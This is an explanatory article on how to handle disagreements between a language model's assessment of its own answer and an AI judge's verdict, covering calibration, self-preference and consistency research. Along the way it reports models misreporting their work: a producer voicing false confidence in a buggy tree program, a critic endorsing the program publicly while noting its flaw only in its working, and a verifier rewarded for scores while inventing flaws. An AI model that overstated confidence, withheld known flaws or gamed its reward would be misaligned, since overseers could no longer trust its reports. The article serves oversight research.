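# When a model and its judge disagree about the model's answer

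## Who disagrees with whom, and why it matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce far more answers than people can read, so developers leave much of the checking to a second model, automatic tests or an answer key. Sometimes the model that wrote an answer expresses confidence in it but the checker rejects it, or the model expresses doubt but the checker passes it. Someone then has to decide which to believe and whether the disagreement is worth an expert's time.

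In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave competition programming problems to a model called Qwen3.5-122B and had a smaller model from the same family, Qwen3.5-35B, grade the solutions. In one example, the two disagreed over a problem that gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n points, where one point is the root and every other point has a parent. Each point's count is the number of points in the branch below it, plus itself, and the counts must add up to exactly s. If no such tree exists, the program must print "No".

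The larger model's program printed "No" whenever the requested total s was below n or above n(n+1)/2. The upper limit is right, since a single chain reaches it, but the lower limit is too low. In the flattest tree, every other point hangs directly from the root, so the root counts n, the remaining n − 1 points count 1 each, and the total is 2n − 1. With three points the minimum is therefore 5, but the program accepts a request for 3 and prints a tree. The larger model wrote, "I am confident in the correctness of this solution". The smaller model worked through the three-point case, got 5 where the request was for 3, and marked the program wrong. The smaller model was right, as the program passed only four of ten hidden tests.

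The same two models also produced the reverse case. On a problem called "Two Teams", the larger model wrote a program that passed all ten tests. The smaller model rejected it, claiming that it would write to position −1 of a list, which in Python overwrites the last element, but the line just above prevents this. In both disputes, an outside observer would see a confident author and a judge that cites a specific bug.

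The *producer* is the model that wrote the disputed answer (Elasky and colleagues call it the proposer). Its *self-assessment* is its own statement or score of whether the answer is correct. The *judge* is whatever gives the external *verdict*, a decision to accept or reject the answer. A *conflict* is a case in which the self-assessment and the verdict differ. Some set-ups add a *critic*, a model that argues about the answer's flaws but does not decide. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic in the tree dispute with the decisive objection, but in the transcript the critic endorses the program in its speeches, and the judge rejects it. The critic mentions the 2n − 1 limit only in its working, where it also cites an instruction not to change its position.

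An expert can settle a conflict by re-examining the answer, but experts' time is scarce. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the slowness and cost of human marking as a main reason AI judges exist. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had mathematicians score model-written proofs and found that scoring took longer as the problems grew harder and the errors subtler.

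### The four combinations

| | Judge accepts the answer | Judge rejects the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producer stands by the answer | Agreement. If both are wrong, a faulty answer passes. | Conflict: endorsed but rejected |
| Producer doubts the answer | Conflict: doubted but accepted | Agreement. If both are wrong, a good answer is lost. |

When an answer is either right or wrong, and the model and the judge apply the same standard, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is wrong. If it is the judge, then an "endorsed but rejected" case is a right answer that the judge rejected (a false rejection), and a "doubted but accepted" case is a wrong answer that the judge accepted (a false acceptance). When the model and the judge agree, they may both be right or both be wrong.

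Elasky and colleagues also showed the tree program to the same judge without a debate transcript. The judge traced the three sample inputs and one trivial case, checked off a list of properties and accepted the program. The producer and judge therefore agreed on a program that fails six tests out of ten, and anyone who looked only at disagreements would have missed it. In a pilot trial on a mathematics problem about 25 students and some candy, the producer answered 300 and the critic declared the arithmetic verified, though the official answer is different. The critic had checked the arithmetic under the producer's interpretation of the problem but had not checked the interpretation.

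Two models may also miss the same fault because they tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. Mixing developers may not reduce this overlap among judges, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judge models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on past closing prices of the American stock market. Both were right more than 90% of the time, but their remaining failures coincided more than twice as often as expected by chance. This is why *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that auditors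 who do not know the judge's verdict review a random sample of cases that nobody flagged, including agreements.

### Who or what contradicts the producer

People use "disagreement" for three situations that carry quite different evidence.

A single model can reject its own answer without any outside judge. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but replied "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. This is called generator–validator inconsistency. Detecting it takes two separate queries, one that requests an answer and one that asks the model to check it. A model that replied "correct" to every check would look perfectly consistent, so for some tasks Li and colleagues also requested deliberately wrong answers, which a consistent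 model should then reject, and for others they offered the answer as one of two options in random order. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, was consistent 76% of the time. A contradiction between the two replies doesn't show which one is wrong, though in the 7+8 example it was the check.

A second model can contradict the producer, as in the tree dispute. Shao and colleagues saw the same pattern in mathematics. When their model wrote and assessed a proof in one pass, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. This is a reason to trust the verifier, but verifiers have faults too. Shao and colleagues rewarded the first version of theirs for matching experts' scores, so it could receive the full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. A human grader's disagreement with AI judges doesn't settle who is right either.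 In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model re-marked 40 such disputes blind and agreed with the judges in about 45% of them.

A test suite or an answer key can also contradict the producer. Marking then involves no opinion, but the result can still be wrong because tests can have bugs. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a widely used collection of 1,140 Python tasks, and flagged at least one quality problem in 646 of them (57%). One test required three files to be named "txt", which would make them overwrite one another, so a correct program that gives them distinct names fails. A language model did the flagging, so the 57% is rough, though the audit independently caught nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly.

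Answer keys have a narrower problem, which is that they usually cover only the final result. In another of the mathematics pilots, the producer reached the right number for an inequality without justifying the step the proof depended on, and the critic accepted it. If the producer had expressed doubt about that step, the case would count as "doubted but accepted". The rule that exactly one party must be mistaken would then fail, because the producer would be right about the proof and the key would be right about the number.

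### An answer is only an implicit endorsement

An ordinary exchange leaves the lower row of the table empty. A model usually answers a question whether its answer is well founded or close to a guess, and giving the answer endorses it only by implication. ChatGPT's two replies about 7+8 show how much a model's answer can differ from its assessment of that answer.

A model has to be asked to assess its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes one recent form of self-assessment, a "confession" that the model produces separately from its main answer and that is scored only on honesty during training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model first answers the user, and a separate system message then prompts it to report how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was uncertain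 about.

The role a model has when it makes a statement also matters. The producer said "I am confident in the correctness of this solution" in a speech where its task was to argue for its own program, under rules that barred either side from switching position. If asked neutrally, it might have made the same claim or a more hesitant one, and we can't tell which from the transcript.

### Easier checks and weaker judges

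Asking a model to check an answer makes most sense when checking is easier than answering, as it often is. Usually this is because producing a solution means finding it among many candidates, while a check looks at only one. A Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, can be very hard to find but is easy to confirm by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) showed that models can learn to confirm such cycles without being able to generate them. (Whether the search can be avoided in general is the open question of P versus NP.) Checking a fact is easier more in the way that picking a name from a list is easier than recalling it. When Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but it accepted the true score in 80% of cases and rejected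 a false one in 88%. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged 76–91% of solutions correctly. Part of that judging accuracy requires no ability to check, since a judge that accepted every solution would be right about as often as the producer.

The advantage is not universal. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that for creative writing and other work without an exact test, the verifier can judge quality only approximately, so using it to pick answers raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing about any one of them. Proofs in ordinary mathematical language are also hard to check. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) calls verifying them daunting even for experienced mathematicians, and describes the results of having models check their own work as mixed.

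A judge may be weaker than the producer to save money, because it has to run on every answer. The most capable model available also has no stronger model to judge it. Elasky and colleagues designed their experiments so that the producer was the better solver in every pairing. The gap was widest on a set of abstract visual puzzles, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. A weaker judge relies on checking an answer being easier than producing one. Even then, it is likely to be less accurate than a stronger judge, since *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that bigger models are generally more accurate at both answering and judging. But if accurate models share more of their mistakes, a stronger judge may miss the same mistakes the producer does.

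### What the expert stands to gain

Suppose, for illustration, that a judge has issued 1,000 verdicts, 100 of them wrong, and that the model's self-assessment conflicts with the verdict in 150 cases. If 60 of the wrong verdicts are among the conflicts, an expert who reviews those 150 cases corrects 60 verdicts, compared with about 15 in a random sample of the same size. The other 40 wrong verdicts remain among the agreements. If conflicts are unrelated to the judge's errors, the expert corrects only about 15, and the computing used for the 1,000 self-assessments is wasted. The result can be even worse if the model rates nearly all its own answers as correct, because almost every correct rejection by the judge then creates a conflict, and the expert mostly reviews verdicts that were already right.

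The effort a review takes also depends on what the model reports along with its doubt. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI argues that it is easier to verify one thing a model admits to having done wrong than to find every possible issue in the original answer. So a self-assessment that names the suspect step may save the expert time even when it doesn't help identify which answers need review.

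A model's honest doubt about an answer the judge accepted is probably more useful to an expert than its defense of an answer the judge rejected. When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, a false acceptance rewards flawed reasoning, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from good work. False acceptances were also the more common mistake in most of the set-ups Elasky and colleagues tried. But experts will not see many of these doubts if other models are as reluctant to admit faults as DeepSeek's proof-writing model was before it was trained to assess its own work.

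## Obtaining the producing model's own assessment

Developers have five common ways to get a self-assessment from a producer, which differ in cost and don't all measure the same thing. The tree program from the previous section, which was wrong about the smallest total a tree can have, can illustrate each.

### Five ways to ask

The cheapest method is a yes/no check. The producer sees the problem and the finished answer and replies with one word:

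> Here is a programming problem and a program meant to solve it. Does the program give a correct result for every valid input? Reply "yes" or "no".

The model only has to reread the problem and the answer and write one word. That word is enough to count conflicts, but it doesn't show whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided.

A developer can recover that difference by reading probabilities instead of words. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and some providers disclose these figures. The prompt barely changes:

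> Is the program above a correct solution? (A) True (B) False. Reply with one letter.

The score, which researchers call P(True), is the probability of the letter A, as in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026). In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked whether an answer contained flaws and divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the flaw score is 0.75. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that such self-evaluations were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, meaning that answers with a score of 80% were right about 80% of the time, and less well calibrated without them. Models also did significantly better when they saw many of their other attempts next to the one they had to check. P(True) takes no more compute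 than a yes/no check, but it requires access to the token probabilities. It may also be less informative for a model that reasons at length first, since the reasoning can determine the verdict before the model writes the letter.

A stated confidence works with any model:

> How likely is it that the program above is correct? Reply with a number from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right).

This costs a few tokens and measures only what the model writes about its confidence, which can be almost empty of information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a finer version. The developer starts the model's reply with "0."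 and reads the probability of each of the ten digits that could come next. The score is the average of the digits' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities:

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model assigns 60% probability to the digit 9 and 40% to the digit 7, the score is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.87. An ordinary reading would show only the 9.

Agreement among repeated samples requires no question about the answer at all. The developer sends the original task again, in separate conversations, and counts how often the same result comes back:

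> Write a program that solves the following problem.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 samples per question and scored each question by the share that gave the most common answer. For a dispute about one answer, the share of samples that match that answer is more useful. Matches are easy to count when the answer is a number or a letter. Programs that look different can be equivalent, so a developer would have to run them on the same inputs and compare their output. If most of the sampled programs printed "No" for three points and a total of 3, the disputed program, which printed a tree, would be in the minority. The method measures how consistently the model reaches an answer, and drawing 50 samples takes about 50 times as much compute as the original answer.

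The last option is a written self-critique:

> Find the most serious flaw in the program above. Give an input on which it fails and explain why. If you find no flaw, write "none".

A critique tests whether the model can describe a flaw well enough for someone else to confirm it. It takes longer to write than a score, and someone then has to check whether the flaw is real. The option to reply "none" matters because a model that has to criticize will criticize even a perfect answer. Saunders and colleagues did not give their model that option, and instead used a separate score to decide whether to request a critique. When labelers looked for flaws that other people had deliberately hidden in summaries, they found them 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. The producer can also be asked to repair its own answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024),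 a survey, concluded that this works in tasks where reliable external feedback is available.

Ding compared three of the scores on 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, using OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the stated confidence was readable in only 39 of the 50 cases. A combination of the scores ranked the answers no better than agreement alone, although its values were much closer to the actual accuracy. It is therefore not clear that a developer who skips repeated sampling loses much.

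### Where the answer appears, and what the model knows about it

Asked the same question, a model can rate its answer differently depending on where the answer appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches (small code changes) for real software bugs and rate how correct each patch was. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. Depending on the version of the experiment, the model rated the patch in the same reply in which it wrote it, in response to a follow-up question, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the patch without naming an author.

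They measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 for the follow-up question and 0.89 in the single reply. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches. A check in the original conversation therefore tends to remove doubts about failing patches, the doubts an expert would most like to see.

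The 0.99 may be specific to this set of patches, since Elasky and colleagues' judges seem to have been less reliable. The drop is probably a better guide than the level. Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer about the security risk of its own code didn't reliably prevent the inflation either.

Developers can easily miss this problem if they test a self-check on another model's answers, because the self-check will look better than it is in use. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patch as Sonnet 4's own.

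Telling the model who wrote the answer matters much less than starting a new conversation. In new conversations, ratings of the same insecure patches typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. A new conversation costs more because the provider can't reuse its earlier computation, but it is worth paying for, while there is little need to disguise the author.

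A developer should also record the self-assessment before the producer sees the judge's verdict. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked P(True) through dialogues about factual questions and found that it barely changed when the model was asked again or when the other party agreed, but did change when the other party contradicted the answer. A judge's rejection could well have the same effect, though the contradiction in these dialogues didn't come from a judge. If the producer's score falls because it has read the rejection, an "endorsed but rejected" case looks like agreement, even if the judge was wrong. One small model's stated confidence also drifted with the number of turns, regardless of evidence, which is a reason to ask at the same point in the conversation every time.

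### How overconfident models are

A model can estimate its chances before attempting a problem or judge an answer it has already written, and only the second is the kind of self-assessment needed here. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied estimates made before an attempt in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average stated chance of success was 62%, and it settled about 10%. The gap is larger than it would be on problems someone else had picked, because the model was more likely to choose conjectures whose difficulty it underestimated.

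Results on ordinary questions are more mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence on 200 questions. Several did worse than a calibrated guesser would, despite reasonable accuracy, while two did better than the human tester. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and newer models weren't always better than older ones. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse, as *Position* (2026) notes. A developer can't infer from a model's benchmark scores that its confidence is reliable.

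Agreement among samples can mislead in the same way, because a model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer. Ding analyzed samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from gpt-4.1 and two smaller related models. On 77% of GPQA entries, gpt-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. When told to reason step by step, gpt-4.1-mini was less consistent but at least as accurate, and 28% of its highly consistent answers were wrong.

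The participants hadn't recorded exact model versions, but Ding reran 48 questions with fixed versions and again found more agreement at equal accuracy. These models date from 2025, but an exploratory check on newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, suggested the same pattern, and the two companies' models made some of the same errors. For someone deciding whether to override a judge, the producer giving the same answer 45 times out of 50 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

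### Is self-preference deserved?

Models often favor their own text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 compared news summaries, it preferred its own 88% of the time and the alternative 3% of the time, with no clear preference in the rest. This preference would be justified if GPT-4's summaries were better, but there is no answer key for summaries to check that against.

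Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks in mathematics, factual knowledge and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, in both orders because models can favor whichever answer comes first. The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers and the more often that preference was correct. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it chose its own.

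When its own answer was the wrong one, the same model still preferred it in 86% of the mathematics cases and 73% of the factual ones. This is consistent with the earlier result because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong, so these bad choices make up a small share of the total. But an answer that a judge has already rejected is more likely than usual to be wrong, so the 86% may be the more relevant number in a conflict.

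The 86% doesn't show favoritism by itself. A question too hard for a model to answer may also be too hard for it to judge, so it might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by keeping the question and the better answer but replacing the judge's own inferior answer with one from another model that was also inferior. If the judge was almost as likely to choose the replacement, its earlier choice had little to do with who wrote the answer.

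This explained most of the effect. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. On mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B had got wrong, it assigned its own answer an average probability of 31% and other models' wrong answers slightly more. Some larger models still showed a real bias. Qwen2.5-72B assigned its own wrong answers a probability of 54%, 20 percentage points more than it assigned the replacements, though this rests on only 20 problems. On factual questions the excess was 19 points. Chen and colleagues had found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found the benefit inconsistent when they applied the control.

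Both studies used older models and had them choose between two answers, whereas a self-assessment usually concerns one. Subject to those limits, a model that defends its own wrong answer has most likely failed to see the error, and would often have missed it in another model's work too. This fits the finding that telling a model who wrote an answer barely changes its rating. The inflated ratings that Khullar and colleagues measured came from presenting the answer as part of the model's own earlier output. Asking in a new conversation can largely avoid this.

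### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error in their own replies as readily as one in a user's message, by planting identical errors in both places. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. When the wrong answer was in the user's message, the model pointed out the mistake. When the same words began the model's own reply, it stopped there without correcting the mistake. Tsui tested 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering, using questions that ranged from trivial ones like this to multi-step mathematics.

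The headline result is an average blind spot of 64.5%, which is easy to misread as the share of errors the models failed to correct. It is a relative loss:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after an error in the user's message and 28.4% of the time after the same error in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28.4/80 = 64.5%. This is lower than its 71.6% failure rate on errors in its own reply because it also fails to recover from 20% of the errors in the user's message.

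These errors were planted to show that a model can correct an error in one place but fail to correct it in the other. When models were shown errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3–10.8%. That is a lower bound on how many they could have caught, but it suggests that moving an answer to a new conversation corrects far fewer ordinary mistakes than the 64.5% might imply.

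Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical example in common fine-tuning sets for chat models contains no correction words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical examples in two large reasoning sets contain 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models already had the ability to correct themselves. Models trained to reason at length showed little or no blind spot. This is consistent with the finding that extra reasoning failed to fix inflated ratings, because correcting an error while writing is a different task from scoring a finished answer.

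### Flaws that models detect but don't state

A model may give an answer a low score and still fail to say what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this in 2022 with models that they had trained both to summarize passages on a given topic and to find flaws in such summaries. Their method compares a score with a critique by giving both the same job, which is to choose the better of two answers:

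1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. To measure detection, it scores each answer for flaws, and the researchers keep the one with the lower flaw score.
3. To measure stated criticism, it writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious flaw.
4. People then rate the answers that each method kept.

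In head-to-head comparisons with the model's ordinary answers, a random choice would win 50% of the time and a perfect choice 75%. If the scores select better answers than the critiques do, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't describe usefully.

This finding does not hold for every task. The scores selected better summaries, and their advantage stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. The scores also did better on a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

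Even for summaries, part of the gap may not come from specific flaws that the model failed to mention. Saunders and colleagues point out that the scoring model might mark a summary as flawed because its style matches a labeler whose summaries tend to have flaws, without having found one. The comparison also favors critiques in one respect, because the model can try objections it has little confidence in and people will filter out the invalid ones.

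It is unclear whether current models still show this gap. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that model critiques are often brief and repeat the original reasoning. That would be consistent with the gap, but weak critiques alone don't show that the model detected more than it wrote. A closer parallel comes from small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated percentages do. A developer should collect a score as well as a critique, and shouldn't dismiss a low score just because the critique names no flaw, since the critic may have left its best objection unstated, as it did in the tree dispute.

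### A calibration check on 100 answers

Before relying on any of these scores, a developer can test them on answers whose correctness is known. The correctness labels have to come from an expert or a trustworthy test suite. If they came from the judge whose verdicts are in dispute, the test would only measure how often the producer and the judge agree.

Suppose that a producer states its confidence in 100 answers, and an expert finds 66 of them right. The developer sorts the answers into three bands (the numbers are invented):

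| Stated confidence | Answers | Average stated | Number right | Actual accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 45 | 75% |
| 70–89% | 25 | 80% | 15 | 60% |
| Below 70% | 15 | 50% | 6 | 40% |

The producer is overconfident in every band, by 20, 20 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error, which weights each gap by the band's share of the answers, is 0.60 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.15 × 10 = 18.5 points. The same measure was 51 points for the forecasts about open conjectures and 41 points for gpt-4.1's agreement scores on GPQA.

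A hundred answers are enough to show that the producer is overconfident in the top band, where the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 63% to 84%, well below the stated 95%. The bottom band has only 15 answers, and its interval runs from about 20% to 64%, so the producer might not be overconfident there at all.

The developer can correct the overconfidence, for example by reading a stated 95% as 75%, but this doesn't improve how the scores rank the answers. A randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time, counting ties as half, which is not much better than chance.

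The ranking determines how useful the producer's doubts are. If the developer counts any confidence below 70% as doubt, 15 answers fall below the cutoff, including 9 of the 34 wrong ones. Raising the cutoff to 90% increases this to 40 answers, of which 19 are wrong and 21 are right.

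## Measuring how often a model rejects its own answers

A developer without an answer key can still measure how often a model accepts its own answers when asked to check them. This rate is easy to get but also easy to misread, because a model that accepts every one of its answers can still often be wrong.

### Why the simple count misleads

The simplest measure of generator–validator consistency is the share of its own answers that a model accepts. Besides giving a perfect score to a model that always replies "yes", this count has a drawback that shows up when it is compared with accuracy. If a model answers a share *a* of questions correctly, and accepts a share *s* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, then

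consistency = a × s + (1 − a) × f

A perfect checker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, so its consistency equals its accuracy, *a*. A model that is right 70% of the time and checks perfectly therefore rejects 30% of its own answers. If consistency is higher than accuracy, the model must be accepting some wrong answers, and the minimum number rises with consistency. For example, if the same model accepted 90% of its answers, at least 20 of every 100 answers it gave would be wrong ones it had accepted.

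Li and colleagues instead use a randomized test that includes deliberately wrong answers and shuffles the options, so a model that always replies "yes" or always picks option A scores only about 50%. For factual questions, the model writes both options itself. If asked for Bruce Willis's real first name, for example, it might write "Walter" as the correct answer and "John" as a misleading one. To be consistent, it must then pick "Walter".

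Suppose that a model writes 100 answers it intends to be right and 100 it intends to be wrong, then accepts 90 of the first group and 60 of the second. The simple count gives 90%. The randomized measure gives (90 + 40) / 200 = 65%, which is lower because the model also accepts many answers it meant to be wrong. The model rejects 10% of the answers it meant to be right, and a developer who wants to know how many contradictions to expect in ordinary use should record that rate separately, since it can't be read off the remaining 35%.

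The 76% for GPT-4, from June 2023, is an average of randomized scores over five tasks that differ enormously:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 95.3% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting a sentence in a given style | 94.3% | 92.6% |
| Addition and subtraction | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| Changing one number in an equation to reach a target | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Writing as a persona who disagrees with the task | 52.0% | 79.6% |

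Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4's 76% is about halfway from guessing to perfect consistency. On the persona task, its checks were barely better than guessing. These models are long out of date, but the spread between tasks is a good reason not to quote a single consistency figure for a model.

### Scoring every candidate answer

Li and colleagues test only answers that the model has written. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition that also covers answers the model could have written but probably wouldn't. Under this definition, the more likely a model is to produce an answer, the more confidently it should accept that answer.

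Both scores are log-odds. The generator score is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model writes the candidate, measured in practice as the probability of the candidate's first token. The validator score is log(P(yes) / P(no)), where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model answers "yes" and "no" when asked whether the candidate is correct. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores over all candidates and questions, and ranges from −1 to 1.

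The two definitions can give opposite results. Suppose that a model has to complete the sentence "A poodle is a kind of", with these invented probabilities for four candidates:

| Candidate | Chance of writing it | Generator log-odds | Chance of accepting it | Validator log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 50% | 0.0 | 90% | 2.2 |
| terrier | 20% | −1.4 | 10% | −2.2 |
| animal | 5% | −2.9 | 95% | 2.9 |
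| mammal | 1% | −4.6 | 99% | 4.6 |

The model's most likely answer is "dog", and it accepts "dog" when asked, so it is consistent by the simple count. But the correlation over the four candidates is −0.57, because the model is surest about the word it is least likely to write. The simple count also depends on how the developer draws the answers. If the developer samples at random instead of taking the most likely answer, the model writes "terrier" one time in five and then usually rejects it.

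Rodriguez and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model answered "Yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, although "mammal" ranked far down as a completion. For olives, "fruit" was the most likely completion, but the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. The correlation between completion scores and yes-or-no scores was 0.76 for questions about categories like these and 0.58 for choosing synonyms in context. These correlations are partly due to both scores being higher for true candidates than for false ones. Among true candidates alone, they were 0.55 and 0.33.

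A low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the model contradicts itself, though. A poodle is both a dog and a mammal, but most people would finish "A poodle is a" with "dog". The candidates' probabilities also have to add up to 100% when the model writes, whereas the model can accept all of them when it checks. For a dispute about an answer the model has already given, the acceptance rate is more relevant. The correlation is more informative when a model has to judge answers it would rarely write, such as another model's.

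### Ten models and 491 concepts

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a much broader test on ten models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They drew questions from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work, and had each model name the concept behind each question in up to three words, such as "Bayes' rule". This produced 491 concepts. The model then wrote something that depended on the concept, and a new query tested whether it would treat its own text the same way. There were 12 tests of this kind, with 3,951 results in total:

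- In two tests, the model altered a multiple-choice question and then had to solve the altered version. For example, it might turn "What is 3 + 5?" into "What is 3 + 15?" without adding 18 to the options, after which it should choose "None of the above".
- In four tests, the model wrote an answer with an explanation. Depending on the test, the instructions called for a correct explanation, a wrong one, an incomplete one, or a wrong answer with a wrong explanation. The model then had to confirm that its text fitted that description.
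- In six tests, the model wrote examples, non-examples or properties of the concept and then had to confirm them.

Averaged over the ten models, these are some of the shares that the models confirmed:

| What the model had written | Confirmed |
| --- | --- |
| An example with at least one false attribute | 96% |
| A valid example of the concept | 94% |
| A correct answer with a correct explanation | 83% |
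| A list of examples | 80% |
| A correct answer with a wrong explanation | 79% |
| A correct answer with an incomplete explanation | 46% |

The 83% figure is the closest to an ordinary self-assessment. It means that models rejected about one in six answers that were meant to be correct and properly explained. The study excluded multiple-choice questions that the model had first answered wrongly, so many of these rejections were probably mistakes, although some explanations may have been faulty. The exclusion probably also makes the models look more consistent than they would be on questions that are hard for them.

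Some of the inconsistency is weak evidence about whether a model understands a concept. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own example, the six-yard line in a soccer stadium, as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it had all three attributes. "Frequently observed" is vague enough that either answer is defensible. A single doubtful item is also enough for a model to reject a whole list. If a model accepts each item 90% of the time, independently, it accepts a list of five only 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been strict rather than confused. It confirmed only 39% of its own lists of true attributes, but whenever it had planted a false attribute in a list, it confirmed that the list contained one.

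To see how stable the results were, Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 of the tests five times each. On average, 92% of the runs matched the most common result for that test. Results in which the model contradicted itself were somewhat less stable (88%) than results in which it agreed with itself (93%). A developer should therefore probably repeat the test before acting on a model's rejection of its own answer.

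The study has a more serious weakness, which is the one that Li and colleagues had repaired. In all ten tests that end in a yes/no check, the consistent reply is "yes". This is true even when the model has to confirm a flaw, because the question then becomes whether the text is an *invalid* example, or whether the explanation is incomplete. A model that always replied "yes" would score 100% on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust the scores so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

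adjusted score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

With chance at 50%, an observed rate of 83% becomes a corrected score of 0.66. This corrects for guessing but not for a tendency to say "yes", and the researchers acknowledge that separating that tendency from consistency needs more work.

### Consistency and clinical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig then asked whether more consistent models are safer. They used MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes from conversations between AI systems and patients. For each mistake, it records which of a set of models repeat it in a similar scenario. In one example, a patient taking medication for heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was really anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms were very consistent with anxiety, then listed warning signs that would need urgent care. The clinicians objected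 that urgent safety instructions should have come first.

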